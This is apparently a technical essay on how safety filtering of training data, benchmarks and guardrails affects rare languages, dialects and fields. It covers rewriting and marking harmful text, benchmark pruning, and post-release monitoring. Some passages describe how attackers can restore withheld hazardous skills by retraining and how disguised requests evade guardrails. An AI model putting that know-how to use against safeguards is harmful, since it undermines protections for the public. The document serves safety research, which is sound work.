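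Human reviewers can't settle every case. *TWGuard* (2026), which adapts a guardrail to Taiwanese usage, used an automatic screen to choose text from two sources for people to label. In the first source, they labelled 48 prompts harmful and 882 harmless. In the second, a Taiwanese forum, they labelled 621 posts harmful and 968 harmless, but the researchers dropped another 420, about a fifth of the forum posts screened, because the annotators were unsure or the posts fell outside the criteria. A developer needs a rule for such documents before the review starts, and for a grave hazard the rule should be to leave them out.

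The second reviewer also has to know the slice of data it reviews. O'Brien and colleagues' classifier was a second reviewer, and it still removed translation exercises. A stronger model that knows little of a dialect could repeat the first filter's mistakes with more confidence. And if most of the flagged documents really are hazardous, even a perfect reviewer will remove most of them.

### Rewriting harmful text or marking it

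When a document is harmful mainly because of its attitude, a developer can rewrite it instead of removing it. *Safety Pretraining* scores documents for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and uses Llama 3.1 8B to rewrite those with scores of 1 to 3 as educational text, in formats such as podcasts and classroom lectures. It turns documents with scores of 4 or 5 into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then turns those conversations into articles with a moral lesson.

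They also inserted a special marker at random positions in harmful text, amounting to 5% of its length. The model learns to predict the marker near harmful material. As the model generates text, a search procedure compares several possible continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to the marker.

The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests after the extra mathematics training that had exposed their weaknesses. From the third row on, each row adds something to the row above.

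| Pretraining data | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten text | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals | 25.1% |
| Plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| Plus markers and the search procedure | About 8% |

The researchers added the parts in a fixed order, so the table doesn't show how well each would work alone. They also trained a model with the marker introduced only in post-training, and it complied about 30% of the time. That model had ordinary pretraining, so the missing rewrites and lessons may account for part of the difference.

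Rewriting can lose the details that make a rare document valuable. In one published example, the original web page says that a postcard shows the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, and that people bought such postcards as souvenirs. The rewritten version is a conversation between a parent and a child about "a postcard from a long time ago", and the published part mentions neither Duluth nor 1920. A model asked to rewrite dialect could similarly turn it into standard English.

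Even so, rewriting text seems to preserve more knowledge than deleting it. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained 1.7B-parameter models on safe text and switched to the rewritten and marked data at different points. A model that had this data from the start answered 12.7% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 10.0% for one that switched after 20% of training and 6.0% for one trained only on safe text. Average accuracy over seven tests differed by only about one point between the first and last models, so the average again showed little of the loss. The rewritten text may also have helped by being clearer than ordinary web pages.

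The best time to switch to the markers depends on how the model generates text. With ordinary sampling, Sam and colleagues found that models tested straight after pretraining were safest if the switch came after 20% or 60% of training, and the model trained only on safe text was the least safe. With the search procedure, using the markers from the start worked best.

Markers are risky for a slice that the classifier misjudges. If 90% of the documents in a dialect carry the marker, the model may learn to associate the marker with the dialect, and the search procedure would then steer the model away from writing in that dialect.

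A method from Minder and colleagues should be safer in this respect. They left harmful documents intact and inserted first-person comments, averaging 53 tokens, on the values at stake. They added comments to an equal amount of harmless text too, so a comment doesn't signal that a document is harmful. The comments lengthened the training data by only 0.55%. In 3B-parameter models, the method improved resistance to jailbreaks compared with both unfiltered and filtered training, and general capabilities were mostly preserved. Adding the comments only near the end of pretraining was enough to improve jailbreak resistance, but not to get the improvement in moral choices that came from adding them earlier too.

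Commenting tolerates poor labels better than the other methods, because a wrongly flagged document stays in the corpus with only an unnecessary remark added, and the model can still learn from every word. The model can also learn from every word of a correctly flagged document, so the method is unsuitable for weapons instructions. I would use it for insults, extremist history or frank writing about sex, where a model needs to understand the text without imitating it.

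### Replacing what the filter removed

A developer who has to delete documents can add harmless ones on the same subject, as O'Brien and colleagues did. If a rare slice has too few extra harmless documents, the developer can repeat existing ones or add synthetic text.

Repeating the surviving documents is easy and keeps the wording authentic. In the worked example, training on the 495 surviving harmless documents ten times would restore the slice to its original weight in the corpus, but it would not restore any word or fact that appeared only in the other 4,455. A model trained repeatedly on so few documents may also start to memorise them.

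Synthetic text can add variety, but only within what the generating model has learned. If that model was trained on little of a dialect, it will probably overuse a few familiar features, and a model trained on its output may learn this exaggerated version as normal. Starting from real text can partly remedy this. *TWGuard* altered the 882 prompts that people had judged harmless to produce 633 harmful ones for training the guardrail. A developer could use real documents in the same way to produce harmless text. The new text would at least start from local subjects and expressions, although 1,000 variations on ten documents would still be narrow.

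None of these studies measured how much synthetic text narrows a dialect or field. A developer can roughly estimate this by comparing the number of distinct words in equal amounts of real and synthetic text, then asking people who know the dialect or field to read both.

Synthetic text can also reverse part of a filter's effect. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite papers on biological threats to contain false information, hoping to make the real knowledge harder to learn. Training on these papers often raised the filtered models' scores on questions about the subject. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models better at spotting cues in multiple-choice questions. A developer who replaces hazardous virology with harmless virology should therefore repeat the tests of hazardous knowledge.

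### Storing the data and returning it later

A developer who stores flagged documents can still use them in a later stage of training or for a later model. To test how quickly models recover, Marosi and Antal trained 12 models of 20M to 300M parameters, each without documents on one subject (astronomy, Rust or Chinese), and then continued training on the unfiltered corpus. Eleven models closed half of the accuracy gap using 1.9% to 7.5% as many tokens on the subject as an unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy from scratch. The twelfth, one of those trained without Chinese, hadn't closed half the gap when its run ended.

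The filtered 7B Rust model closed half of its gap with the unfiltered model after training on another 9.4 million tokens of ordinary corpus, only about 21,000 of which were Rust. After 500 million tokens, 37% of its programs compiled, compared with 41% of the unfiltered model's.

The models relearned quickly because they had already picked up much of the material from other text. When Marosi and Antal retaught a 7B model the names of capital cities but matched them to the wrong countries, the model needed 12 times as much training as it did to relearn the true pairs. A language with no relatives in the corpus could therefore take much longer to recover than Rust did.

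Keeping a small part of the slice throughout training can speed up recovery. Chess models that had kept 3% of the examples of escaping from check needed about a quarter as much training to recover, once the rest were restored, as models that had kept none (95% interval 21% to 31%). This is a reason to keep a small part of the slice that people have reviewed. In the rare slice, 3% of the harmless documents is about 150, which one person could read in five hours. But the result comes from only two small models, and 3% of the chess examples is far more than 150, so the benefit for a rare slice could be much smaller.

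Recovery also takes less training as models improve. The researchers returned the capitals at six points in the training of two 7B models. At the three earliest points, neither model reached the target accuracy before the run ended. At the three latest, one model needed 15%, 11% and 1.8% of the training required from scratch, and the other needed 22%, 12% and 1.1%.

A developer who gets a better classifier next year can add the wrongly removed documents back without training a new model from scratch. For a harmless slice, this is a reason to filter cautiously and correct mistakes later.

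The same result is a concern for hazardous skills, because someone with a model's weights and a modest collection of dangerous text could restore a skill that the filter withheld, and would need less text with each better generation of models. The result for the 3% remnant also applies, because hazardous documents that a filter misses may make the skill easier to restore.

A low score on a hazard test gives little reassurance. Marosi and Antal tried to predict which of two models would relearn a withheld skill faster when both had scored near the bottom on it. Predictions based on the models' own scores were right 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. Predictions based on how well an unfiltered model performed at the same stage of general progress were right 85% of the time.

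Filtering can still delay a model's acquisition of hazardous skills. Chess models that had never trained on a skill needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to acquire it as models that had learned it and then had it removed. The length of the delay depends on how hard the dangerous text is to obtain. A reviewed remnant should therefore contain only harmless documents, and stored hazardous text needs strict security.

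### Giving vetted users more than the public

Some material is too dangerous to give everyone but valuable to a few people, such as virologists. A developer can release a filtered model to the public and give vetted users a model that was also trained on this material. Training both from scratch roughly doubles the cost. The Rust results suggest that a developer could spend less by training the filtered model first and then continuing to train a copy on the withheld text.

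O'Brien and colleagues propose instead that a provider connect the filtered model to a database of sensitive documents for trusted users only, since the model can still use a passage it is given. They did not test such a system. The restriction would hold only while the provider controls the model, because anyone who downloads the weights can supply their own documents. The approach also suits facts better than languages. A database can provide the properties of a virus, but a model that barely knows Hausa can't make good use of documents in Hausa.

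Vetting also burdens users. A university laboratory can apply for access and prove who it is, but speakers of a minority dialect shouldn't have to apply for a model that understands them. Vetting is therefore a poor remedy for mistakes in a language filter.

### Confining a subject to a removable part of the model

Gradient routing could produce both a public version of a model and a version for vetted users in one training run. Ordinarily, every training example can adjust all of a model's parameters, but gradient routing limits examples labelled as belonging to a restricted subject to a designated group of parameters. The developer can later remove that group from the public version and, in principle, keep it for vetted users.

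*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested an improved version, called selective gradient masking, by removing knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. The paper compared it with a weak filter, which deleted only biology articles, and a strict one, which also deleted articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science. Selective gradient masking gave a better trade-off between removing biology and keeping everything else than either filter did.

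It also coped better with labelling errors. Unlabelled biology examples still mostly adjusted the designated parameters, apparently because those parameters already handled the subject. That helps when a classifier misses hazardous documents. In rare slices, the usual error is labelling harmless documents as hazardous, and the method may not protect against it. If a classifier mislabels dialect posts this way, what the model learns from them goes into the removable part, and the public version loses it. Vetted users would still have it, and the developer could correct the mistake later.

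*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies routing to unwanted behaviour in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The model has two small add-on modules. When the system detects unwanted behaviour, it blocks the update to one module and doubles the update to the other, so the overall pressure to learn stays about the same. The developer then switches off the second module. This could help with unwanted behaviour that a model learns late in training, but it doesn't restore text that a filter removed.

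### What active suppression does to neighbouring subjects

Developers who worry about how easily a model can regain a withheld skill may want to go further than filtering. *DETER* describes a way to make a model worse at a subject during pretraining. The researchers removed the documents that looked most medical, which held 20% of the tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on the most medical of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting them.

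The table measures harm to biology, the subject closest to medicine, by the rise in error on biology exam answers relative to an unfiltered model. The last column shows how much more medical text an attacker needed than with filtering alone to bring the model's medical prediction error down to the unfiltered model's level.

| Model size | Harm to biology, filtering alone | Harm to biology, with suppression | Medical text needed by an attacker |
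|---|---|---|---|
| 113M | 0.49 | 1.01 | 3.1 times as much |
| 224M | 0.30 | 0.73 | 4.1 times as much |
| 521M | 0.40 | 0.70 | 13.5 times as much |
| 1,030M | 0.44 | 0.59 | 20.4 times as much |

Suppression harmed biology more than filtering alone at every model size. The extra harm was smallest in the largest model, but the researchers used a gentler setting for that model, so size may not be the reason. The protection is also modest in absolute terms, since an attacker needed only 2.1 million tokens of medical text to restore the largest model, about 0.01% of the number it had trained on.

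How suppression is implemented greatly affects how much it harms performance on related material. Optimisers, the programs that adjust a model's parameters, keep a running record of past updates. In a 113M-parameter model, the error on biology papers rose by 25.6 when ordinary training and suppression shared one record, but by only 0.57 when they had separate records. Resistance to attack was about the same in both cases.

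For rare slices, the greater danger is a wrong label, because suppression trains the model against a misjudged harmless document, whereas a filter only removes it. The researchers point out this risk but did not vary their classifier's quality. In the worked example, the 403 documents with the highest scores would be the natural choice for suppression, but about 91% of them are harmless. A developer who uses suppression should apply it to a document from a sparse slice only if someone who knows the slice has confirmed that the document is hazardous.

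## Evaluating a slice when few test items survive

A developer who has restored removed text to a slice needs a test to see whether the model has improved there. But test sets pass through filters too, and a rare slice may be left with too few questions for a meaningful score.

### How small losses add up

Test builders drop questions for good reasons. A model may be able to guess the answer from the options, or may have memorised a question that leaked into its training data. Annotators may disagree about the answer. A translation may be wrong, or the question may contain harmful wording.

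Most of these filters are likely to remove a larger share of a rare slice than of a common one. Questions in a small language may come from the same few websites as its training text, so more of them will have leaked into the training data. Annotators and translators who only partly understand the language make more mistakes, and a safety classifier may flag harmless phrases. The table tracks a test that its builders translated into two languages.

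| Step | Common language | Rare language |
|---|---|---|
| Questions at the start | 1,000 | 100 |
| After removing guessable questions | 680 | 68 |
| After removing leaked questions | 646 | 51 |
| After removing disputed questions | 588 | 30 |
| After removing bad translations | 558 | 21 |
| After removing harmful wording | 547 | 12 |

The shares are illustrative, though the first step removes the same share that a real biology test lost, and the third uses the earlier figures for annotators who are right 95% and 70% of the time. No single step removes more than 43% of the rare language's questions, but together the steps remove 88%.

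The overall score then barely reflects accuracy in the rare language. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly in the common language, and its accuracy in the rare one falls from 75% to 25%. On the original 1,100 questions, its overall score would drop from 79.5% to 75.0%. On the 559 that survive, it would drop only from 79.9% to 78.8%.

Even a rule about question format can remove more questions from some slices than from others. *SuperGPQA* (2025), a benchmark covering 285 graduate disciplines, screens out questions that ask which option is untrue or most appropriate. Medical exams often ask for the most appropriate treatment, so such a rule could remove far more questions from medicine than from mathematics.

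### The pruning of a biology benchmark

O'Brien and colleagues tested their filters for biological threats on questions from WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) describes 4,157 multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Before publication, the builders dropped any question that an expert flagged as sensitive. The Center for AI Safety's page, *The WMDP Benchmark*, confirms that the public set leaves out questions that reviewers judged especially hazardous.

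The benchmark's first version had 1,520 biology questions. In April 2024 its builders removed some that had too little potential for misuse, according to a copy of their notes on Ecosyste.ms, a software catalogue. That probably explains most of the drop to the 1,273 questions that O'Brien and colleagues started with. By then the benchmark had lost some of its most dangerous questions as well as some of its least dangerous.

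O'Brien and colleagues made two smaller sets from the 1,273 questions. For the first, they gave three language models only the answer options and dropped the 405 questions that all three answered correctly, leaving 868. In the second set, the model doesn't see the options, so they dropped 197 questions that don't work without them, such as those with "all of the above" as an option, leaving 1,076. At least 671 questions are in both sets, so the two scores aren't independent.

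The pruning was justified because random guessing would score 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, and the three models scored 50% to 55% without seeing the questions. The unfiltered model scored 52.8% on the full set, so a preference for long answers could have produced much of its apparent knowledge. A filter that removed all the relevant biology might have seemed to fail on such a test. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) had already reported a similar weakness. The small model gemma-2b-it tended to choose "all of the above" regardless of the other options, which is usually the right answer in this benchmark.

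The pruning also didn't change how whole models ranked. O'Brien and colleagues compared their unfiltered model with six others, and all seven scored 8 to 10 points lower on the 868 questions than on the full set.

But some of the discarded questions did test biology. The unfiltered model answered 73.3% of the 405 guessable questions correctly, and the model with the strong filter answered 49.1%. If those questions had required no biology, the filter should have made little difference. The filter removed about half of the model's advantage over random guessing on both the guessable questions and the others. One discarded question is about the function of a particular influenza enzyme, and only one of its four options describes the enzyme correctly. A model with knowledge of virology can pick that option without seeing the question.

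A narrower rule would keep more of these questions. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, also tests whether models can answer from the options alone, but it flags a question only if they then fail to reconstruct it from those options. The rationale is that a model that can reconstruct the question has probably used relevant knowledge. For a rare slice, a developer could start with this rule and have someone who knows the subject review the flagged questions.

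O'Brien and colleagues name the benchmark's six topics but don't say how many questions each one kept. The table is therefore based on the counts in the first version, on the assumption that every topic lost the same share of its questions. The margins of error are for a score near 50%.

| Topic | First version | Estimate after pruning | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viral vector research | 345 | 197 | ±7 |
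| Enhanced potential pandemic pathogens | 281 | 160 | ±8 |
| Dual-use virology | 240 | 137 | ±8 |
| Expanding access to pathogens | 152 | 87 | ±10 |
| Bioweapons and reverse genetics (two topics together) | 502 | 287 | ±6 |
| All biology | 1,520 | 868 | ±3 |

Over all 868 questions, the strong filter lowered the score by about 8.5 points. A drop that large in any of the first four topics would not be statistically significant if a developer compared the two models' scores as separate samples. Results for the expanding access topic would be the hardest of the four to interpret.

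The true counts could be much more uneven. The benchmark lost 652 questions between the first version and the set of 868, which is more than any of the first four topics originally had. We therefore can't rule out from the totals that one of those topics disappeared.

### What a few answers can show

If a model answers nine of twelve questions correctly, it scores 75%, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from 47% to 91%. That score would be informative only if the test had many more questions.

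| Correct answers | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 12 | 75% | 47% to 91% |
| 30 of 40 | 75% | 60% to 86% |
| 75 of 100 | 75% | 66% to 82% |
| 225 of 300 | 75% | 70% to 80% |

Many evaluations calculate confidence intervals with a formula based on the normal distribution, which performs badly on small samples. If a model gets all twelve questions right, the formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. The Wilson interval runs from 76% to 100%.

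Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Even with 100, the normal formula's 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. For tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, they recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, which takes the middle 95% of this distribution:

Beta(1 + number right, 1 + number wrong)

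For nine out of twelve, that gives 46% to 91%, almost the same as the Wilson interval. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also found that Wilson intervals work well for right-or-wrong answers, as do Jeffreys intervals, which replace each 1 in the formula with 0.5.

Bowyer and colleagues advise calculating a separate interval for each subtask, because having many questions overall doesn't make the score on a small subtask more certain. They point to FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark with around 300 problems in 23 categories, some of which have fewer than three problems. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) describes a set of harmless biology questions, four in each of 25 categories. If a model gets all four right in a category, the interval for its accuracy there is 51% to 100%.

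Safety reports often give only an overall score for each subject. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reports that its model scored 78.1% on WMDP's 1,273 biology questions, with a margin of 2.3 points, and 64.6% on the 408 chemistry questions, with a margin of 4.5 points. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives its model a single chemistry score of 62.4%. But when WMDP's breakdown was published, the chemistry set had only 20 questions on purification and 15 on avoiding detection. A model that got nine of those 15 right would score 60%, with an interval of 36% to 80%.

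The builders wrote few questions on these topics in the first place, so we can't tell from the small counts what later filtering did. But with so few questions, a filter would only have to remove a few to make the results on a topic too unreliable to interpret.

### Planning the number of questions

A developer should decide how many questions each slice needs at the end, then work backwards:

questions to write = questions needed / (share kept at step 1 × share kept at step 2 × …)

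For a score near 50%, a margin of error of 10 points requires about 100 questions, and a margin of five points requires about 380. In the example above, about 12.4% of the questions in the rare language survived filtering, so the test's builders would have to start with 805 to end up with 100. WMDP cost more than $200,000 to develop, or roughly $50 a question. At that price, 805 questions would cost about $40,000.

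Repairing questions usually takes less work than replacing them. Someone can rewrite the options of a guessable question, correct a translation, or ask another annotator to settle a dispute. Running the filters on a pilot set of 50 questions will show which filter removes the most questions.

After filtering, the developer should recount the questions in each slice and fill the gaps. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) did this in *BioTIER* for a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology questions. Fifteen experts wrote the prompts, which needed consensus approval after three rounds of review. The researchers then checked whether the approved prompts covered every theme and type of biological agent, and wrote more where they found gaps. The finished set has 398 prompts that models should refuse for ordinary users and 144 that they should answer.

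The developer can also fill slices with automatically generated questions. *RippleBench* (2025), which measures how removing one subject from a model affects neighbouring subjects, has about 2,600 to 2,750 generated questions at each distance from the removed subject. But the correct answer is B or C in 82% of them, and a model that always chose C would score 44%. The developer therefore needs to check generated questions for shortcuts before counting them towards the target.

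### Comparing models on the same questions

With a small slice, a developer can compare two models more precisely by giving both the same questions and comparing their answers question by question. Suppose an unfiltered model gets 40 of 87 questions right and a filtered one gets 32. If the developer instead treats the scores as separate samples, a gap at least this large would occur about 22% of the time even if the models were equally accurate.

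But suppose both models got the same 30 questions right, the unfiltered model alone got another 10, and the filtered model alone got another 2. Only those 12 questions distinguish the models. If the models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would happen about 4% of the time. The scores are the same as before, but the evidence that the filter did damage is much stronger.

Refusals can distort this comparison if the developer drops unanswered questions. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* mentions that gpt-oss-120b, one of its comparison models, refused 1.7% of the chemistry questions, or about seven. If all seven had been about avoiding detection, dropping them would have removed nearly half of that topic's questions. Developers should keep refused questions in the total and report the refusals separately.

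### Reporting slices without a clear result

An empty slice can look like a pass because it adds no failures to the report, so a table should show each slice's score, interval, and number of questions before and after filtering. This table uses a target of 60% and adds a third language that lost all its questions in filtering.

| Slice | Questions before and after filtering | Score | 95% interval | Result |
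|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common language | 1,000 / 547 | 80% | 77% to 83% | Meets the target |
| Rare language | 100 / 12 | 75% | 47% to 91% | Unclear |
| Third language | 40 / 0 | None | None | Not measured |

The rare language's score is above 60%, but its interval extends well below 60%. The developer should decide what counts as a pass before seeing the scores, and could require the whole interval to be above the target.

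The same caution applies to safety tests. If a model gives no harmful answers to twelve harmful requests, its true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 22%, by the exact limit described earlier. A developer who can't add more requests should treat the slice as untested when deciding whether to release the model.

### When one classifier filters both the training data and the test

Confidence intervals account for chance, but not for a filter that keeps the easiest questions. Suppose a safety classifier flags 90% of the harmless text in a dialect as harmful. The developer uses it to filter the training data, then to remove questions with harmful wording from a 120-question test in the dialect. Twelve questions survive, probably those closest to the standard language, which are likely easiest for the model because it trained on text of the same kind.

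The model gets nine of the twelve surviving items right. If it would have answered only 40% of the 108 removed items correctly, its true score on the dialect is about 43%, below the 47% to 91% interval.

The classifier can also make the model look safer than it is. If the classifier doesn't recognise a slang term for a drug, documents that use the term to explain how to make the drug will stay in the training data. If the developer uses the same classifier to select harmful requests for the safety test, the test will leave out requests containing the term.

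The biology experiment had a milder version of this problem. O'Brien and colleagues built their word list and much of their classifier's training data from a collection of 24,453 papers, which includes the papers that WMDP's builders used to write its questions. Both the filter and the test could miss a threat that the collection doesn't cover. The researchers wrote another 1,000 questions to test whether models could use dangerous information in their prompts, but based them on abstracts from the same collection.

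In another experiment, they retrained models on 150 million tokens of the removed documents that the classifier had scored as most hazardous. This raised WMDP scores less than retraining on the same amount of text from the papers, which suggests that the benchmark follows these papers closely. A close match between filter and test is reasonable for finding out whether filtering can remove a defined body of knowledge, but it provides much less evidence about threats outside that body.

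When few test items survive, the developer can build a small test set for each slice without using the classifier to choose the items. As in the tests with small models, the documents come from the unfiltered slice, and people remove any hazardous ones. The developer can set aside about 200 of these documents at random before training and have people who know the slice write at least 100 questions from them. Experts write the harmful requests from their knowledge of the hazard, not from a list of flagged terms. Marshall and colleagues included some prompts that hide which kind of biological agent they concern, so that a model can't pass just by recognising the names of pathogens.

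Once the test set is final, the developer can run the classifier on it to flag questions without removing any. If the filtered model does much worse than an unfiltered one on the flagged harmless questions, but about as well on the others, the filter probably removed text that the model needed to answer questions in that slice.

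## Monitoring rare uses after release

Tests before release cover only the requests that their builders think of. After release, traffic shows what people actually ask in each slice. This evidence is valuable when a slice has few test items. But monitoring can miss rare uses too. A guardrail may block most requests in a field, a usage report may drop small groups, and review queues may put common or high-scoring cases first.

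### Blocking most of a field

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the most capable model it had made generally available. When classifiers detected a request related to cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers), the system sent it to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user. Anthropic wrote in its launch post that this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at launch.

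Both statements can be true if few sessions are about biology. If 2% of sessions were about biology and 95% of those triggered the fallback, biology would add only 1.9 percentage points to the overall rate. The overall rate could be 5% even if every session in a field triggered the fallback, as long as that field made up less than 5% of sessions. A biologist needs to know the rate within biology, which neither post gives.

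Anthropic was cautious because it judged that the model could give someone developing a biological weapon capabilities they couldn't find elsewhere. Harmful and harmless requests can also look alike. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen. The company expected many false positives but accepted them because refining the classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

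The cost rule supports a low threshold here, because a missed request could contribute to a catastrophe and a user who gets the older model's answer loses less than one who gets a refusal. If that answer is worth 80% as much as the newer model's, the value lost by blocking a harmless request (V) falls from 1 to 0.2. With a loss of 1,000 for a missed request, the threshold falls from 0.001 to 0.0002. This argument is weaker for researchers whose work the older model can't do.

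Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that harmless requests had triggered the safeguards and that some sessions had stopped partway through a task. These reports don't show how often this happened. By August, Anthropic had rewritten the rules for what the classifier should block, consulted experts on the changes, and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%.

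That figure is also an average. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a less capable model, by then Opus 5. If these subjects had caused 10% of the original fallbacks and saw no change, fallbacks on all other biology would have fallen by 94%, while a virologist would have noticed no improvement. In its system card for a later version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but the safeguards were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

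Another of Fable 5's original safeguards weakened its help with some AI development work without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic. If people doing such work produced 0.1% of traffic, it would have affected 30% of their requests. They would also have struggled to report mistakes, because they wouldn't have known the safeguard had acted. Anthropic later revised the system card to describe a fallback to an Opus model instead.

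### How guardrail errors vary by language

A guardrail can also fail in a whole language. *SEA-Guard* (2026) reports tests of guardrails in English and seven Southeast Asian and South Asian languages. The table gives the AUC of three guardrails in three of the languages. AUC is the chance that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| Guardrail | Language | F1 | AUC | False positive rate |
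|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Model Armor | English | 47.8 | 67.2% | 8.3% |
| Google Model Armor | Tamil | 46.5 | 62.4% | 13.2% |
| Google Model Armor | Burmese | 29.2 | 48.1% | 12.0% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | English | 42.2 | 79.1% | 2.0% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | Tamil | 32.7 | 75.6% | 1.4% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | Burmese | 3.1 | 57.2% | 0.0% |
| SEA-Guard-12B | English | 79.9 | 90.8% | 27.2% |
| SEA-Guard-12B | Tamil | 79.5 | 88.6% | 26.6% |
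| SEA-Guard-12B | Burmese | 78.0 | 89.2% | 28.9% |

Google Model Armor flagged harmless Tamil items about 1.6 times as often as harmless English ones. ShieldGemma had a false positive rate of zero in Burmese, but its low F1 shows that it also caught almost no harmful items.

The AUC can help show whether a separate threshold would improve results. ShieldGemma ranks Tamil items nearly as well as English ones, so a lower threshold for Tamil would probably recover some of the lost F1. In Burmese, its scores barely separate harmful items from harmless ones, so no threshold would work well. SEA-Guard-12B, which the researchers built, performs about equally well in all three languages, but it flags more than a quarter of harmless items in each.

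The type of harm can matter more than the language. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), a larger version of ShieldGemma flagged only 6% of misinformation prompts in English, its best language, compared with 2% in Nepali and none in Igbo.

Some newer guardrails show smaller gaps between languages. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports an F1 of 87.1 in English and 83.1 averaged over 17 languages. *Exstill* (2026) compares six guardrails on prompts in French, Spanish, Portuguese, German and Chinese. Llama Guard 4 scored 56.3, and the other five scored between 83.4 and 88.3. Two of the guardrails came within a point of each other at detecting harm, but one flagged 9.8% of harmless items and the other flagged more than twice as many.

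High scores may also depend on how researchers build the tests. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* notes that one guardrail is said to cover 119 languages, but multilingual safety data relies heavily on machine translation from English. For *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead had language models write requests directly in each language, based on local AI regulations, and then disguised the harmful ones as professional or bureaucratic inquiries. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B had an F1 of 0.85 on a set of translated prompts, but caught only 44% of the plain harmful requests in the new test and 4% of the disguised ones.

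Translation is one possible reason for the drop. Another is that some of the regulations concern how companies develop and deploy AI, which a general guardrail may not cover. The best existing guardrail caught 72% of the disguised requests, but the researchers had given it the relevant rule with each request. The test covers only languages with plenty of digital text, such as Japanese and Turkish. A developer working with a rare language therefore has to measure both kinds of error in that language and for the identity groups that Stranisci and colleagues audited.

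### Why usage reports drop small groups

A developer may not see these errors in a usage report, because such reports often leave out small groups. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system, since renamed Anthropic Insights, for studying how people use Claude without staff reading their conversations. A model summarises each conversation, an algorithm groups similar summaries into clusters, and a model describes each cluster. The system discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations.

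Anthropic also sets minimums for geographic data. According to its *Data Documentation* (2026), a country needed at least 200 conversations and a region within a country at least 100. The "not_classified" category combines conversations filtered out for privacy with those the system couldn't classify, so its size doesn't show how much the privacy rules removed.

A report about a small group can expose its members even when it contains no names. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) gives the example of learning something sensitive about the members of one recognisable religious congregation. The safe group size depends on the subject, because narrowing a cluster to twenty real people does less harm if the subject is swimming than if it is breakups.

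The system also suppresses small overlaps between clusters, but readers can sometimes work out the missing number. For example, if 70% of a cluster's 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% show medium, the remaining one must show high frustration.

*Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) describes a more formal method that adds random noise to each cluster's count, which limits what the result reveals about any one record. The method publishes a description only if the noisy count is at least 50. The planned sample size in the experiments was 2,000 records, so a subject had to make up roughly 2.5% of the sample to appear.

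Such limits can hide a serious problem in a rare slice. Suppose a service handles 2,000,000 conversations a month, 2,000 of them in the slice, and the guardrail wrongly blocks 30% of those 2,000. In a 2026 pilot, three outside research groups each studied about 250,000 conversations with Claude. A sample of that size from this service would contain about 250 conversations from the slice, enough to pass a minimum of 200. But only about 75 of them would be blocked conversations, which is below the minimum, so the report would leave out the blocked conversations in the slice.

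Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially. Privacy testers couldn't identify any users in the pilot data, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Higher minimums would make such links less likely, but they would also hide more rare uses.

Anthropic's safety staff turn the minimums off when they use the system, and only a few people can see the results. This helps, but the clustering may still put a few unusual conversations in a larger group. Tamkin and colleagues warn that the system isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

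Another option is to merge small groups. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025) combines Burundi, Somalia and six other countries into an East Africa region, and pools data going back to late 2024. This gives a steadier estimate, but a regional average can hide a country whose language the guardrail handles badly. A report should list the groups it merged or dropped and give their combined size.

### Queues that put common cases first

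If reviewers can't read every flagged conversation and start with the largest clusters, they may never reach a slice with only two harmful conversations a month.

Ranking conversations by score can also push a slice down the review queue. Suppose the scores of harmful conversations average 0.80 in English and 0.65 in a dialect, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in both. If reviewers have time only for scores above 0.75, they will see 84% of the harmful English conversations and 2% of those in the dialect. Such a gap is plausible because harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower in the tests described earlier. Developers can reserve some review time for each slice and rank conversations only against others in the same slice.

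### Sampling by slice

Reading flagged conversations reveals nothing about the harm that a guardrail missed. For that, reviewers also need a random sample. If a share h of conversations is harmful, the chance of finding at least one harmful conversation among n is:

1 − (1 − h)^n

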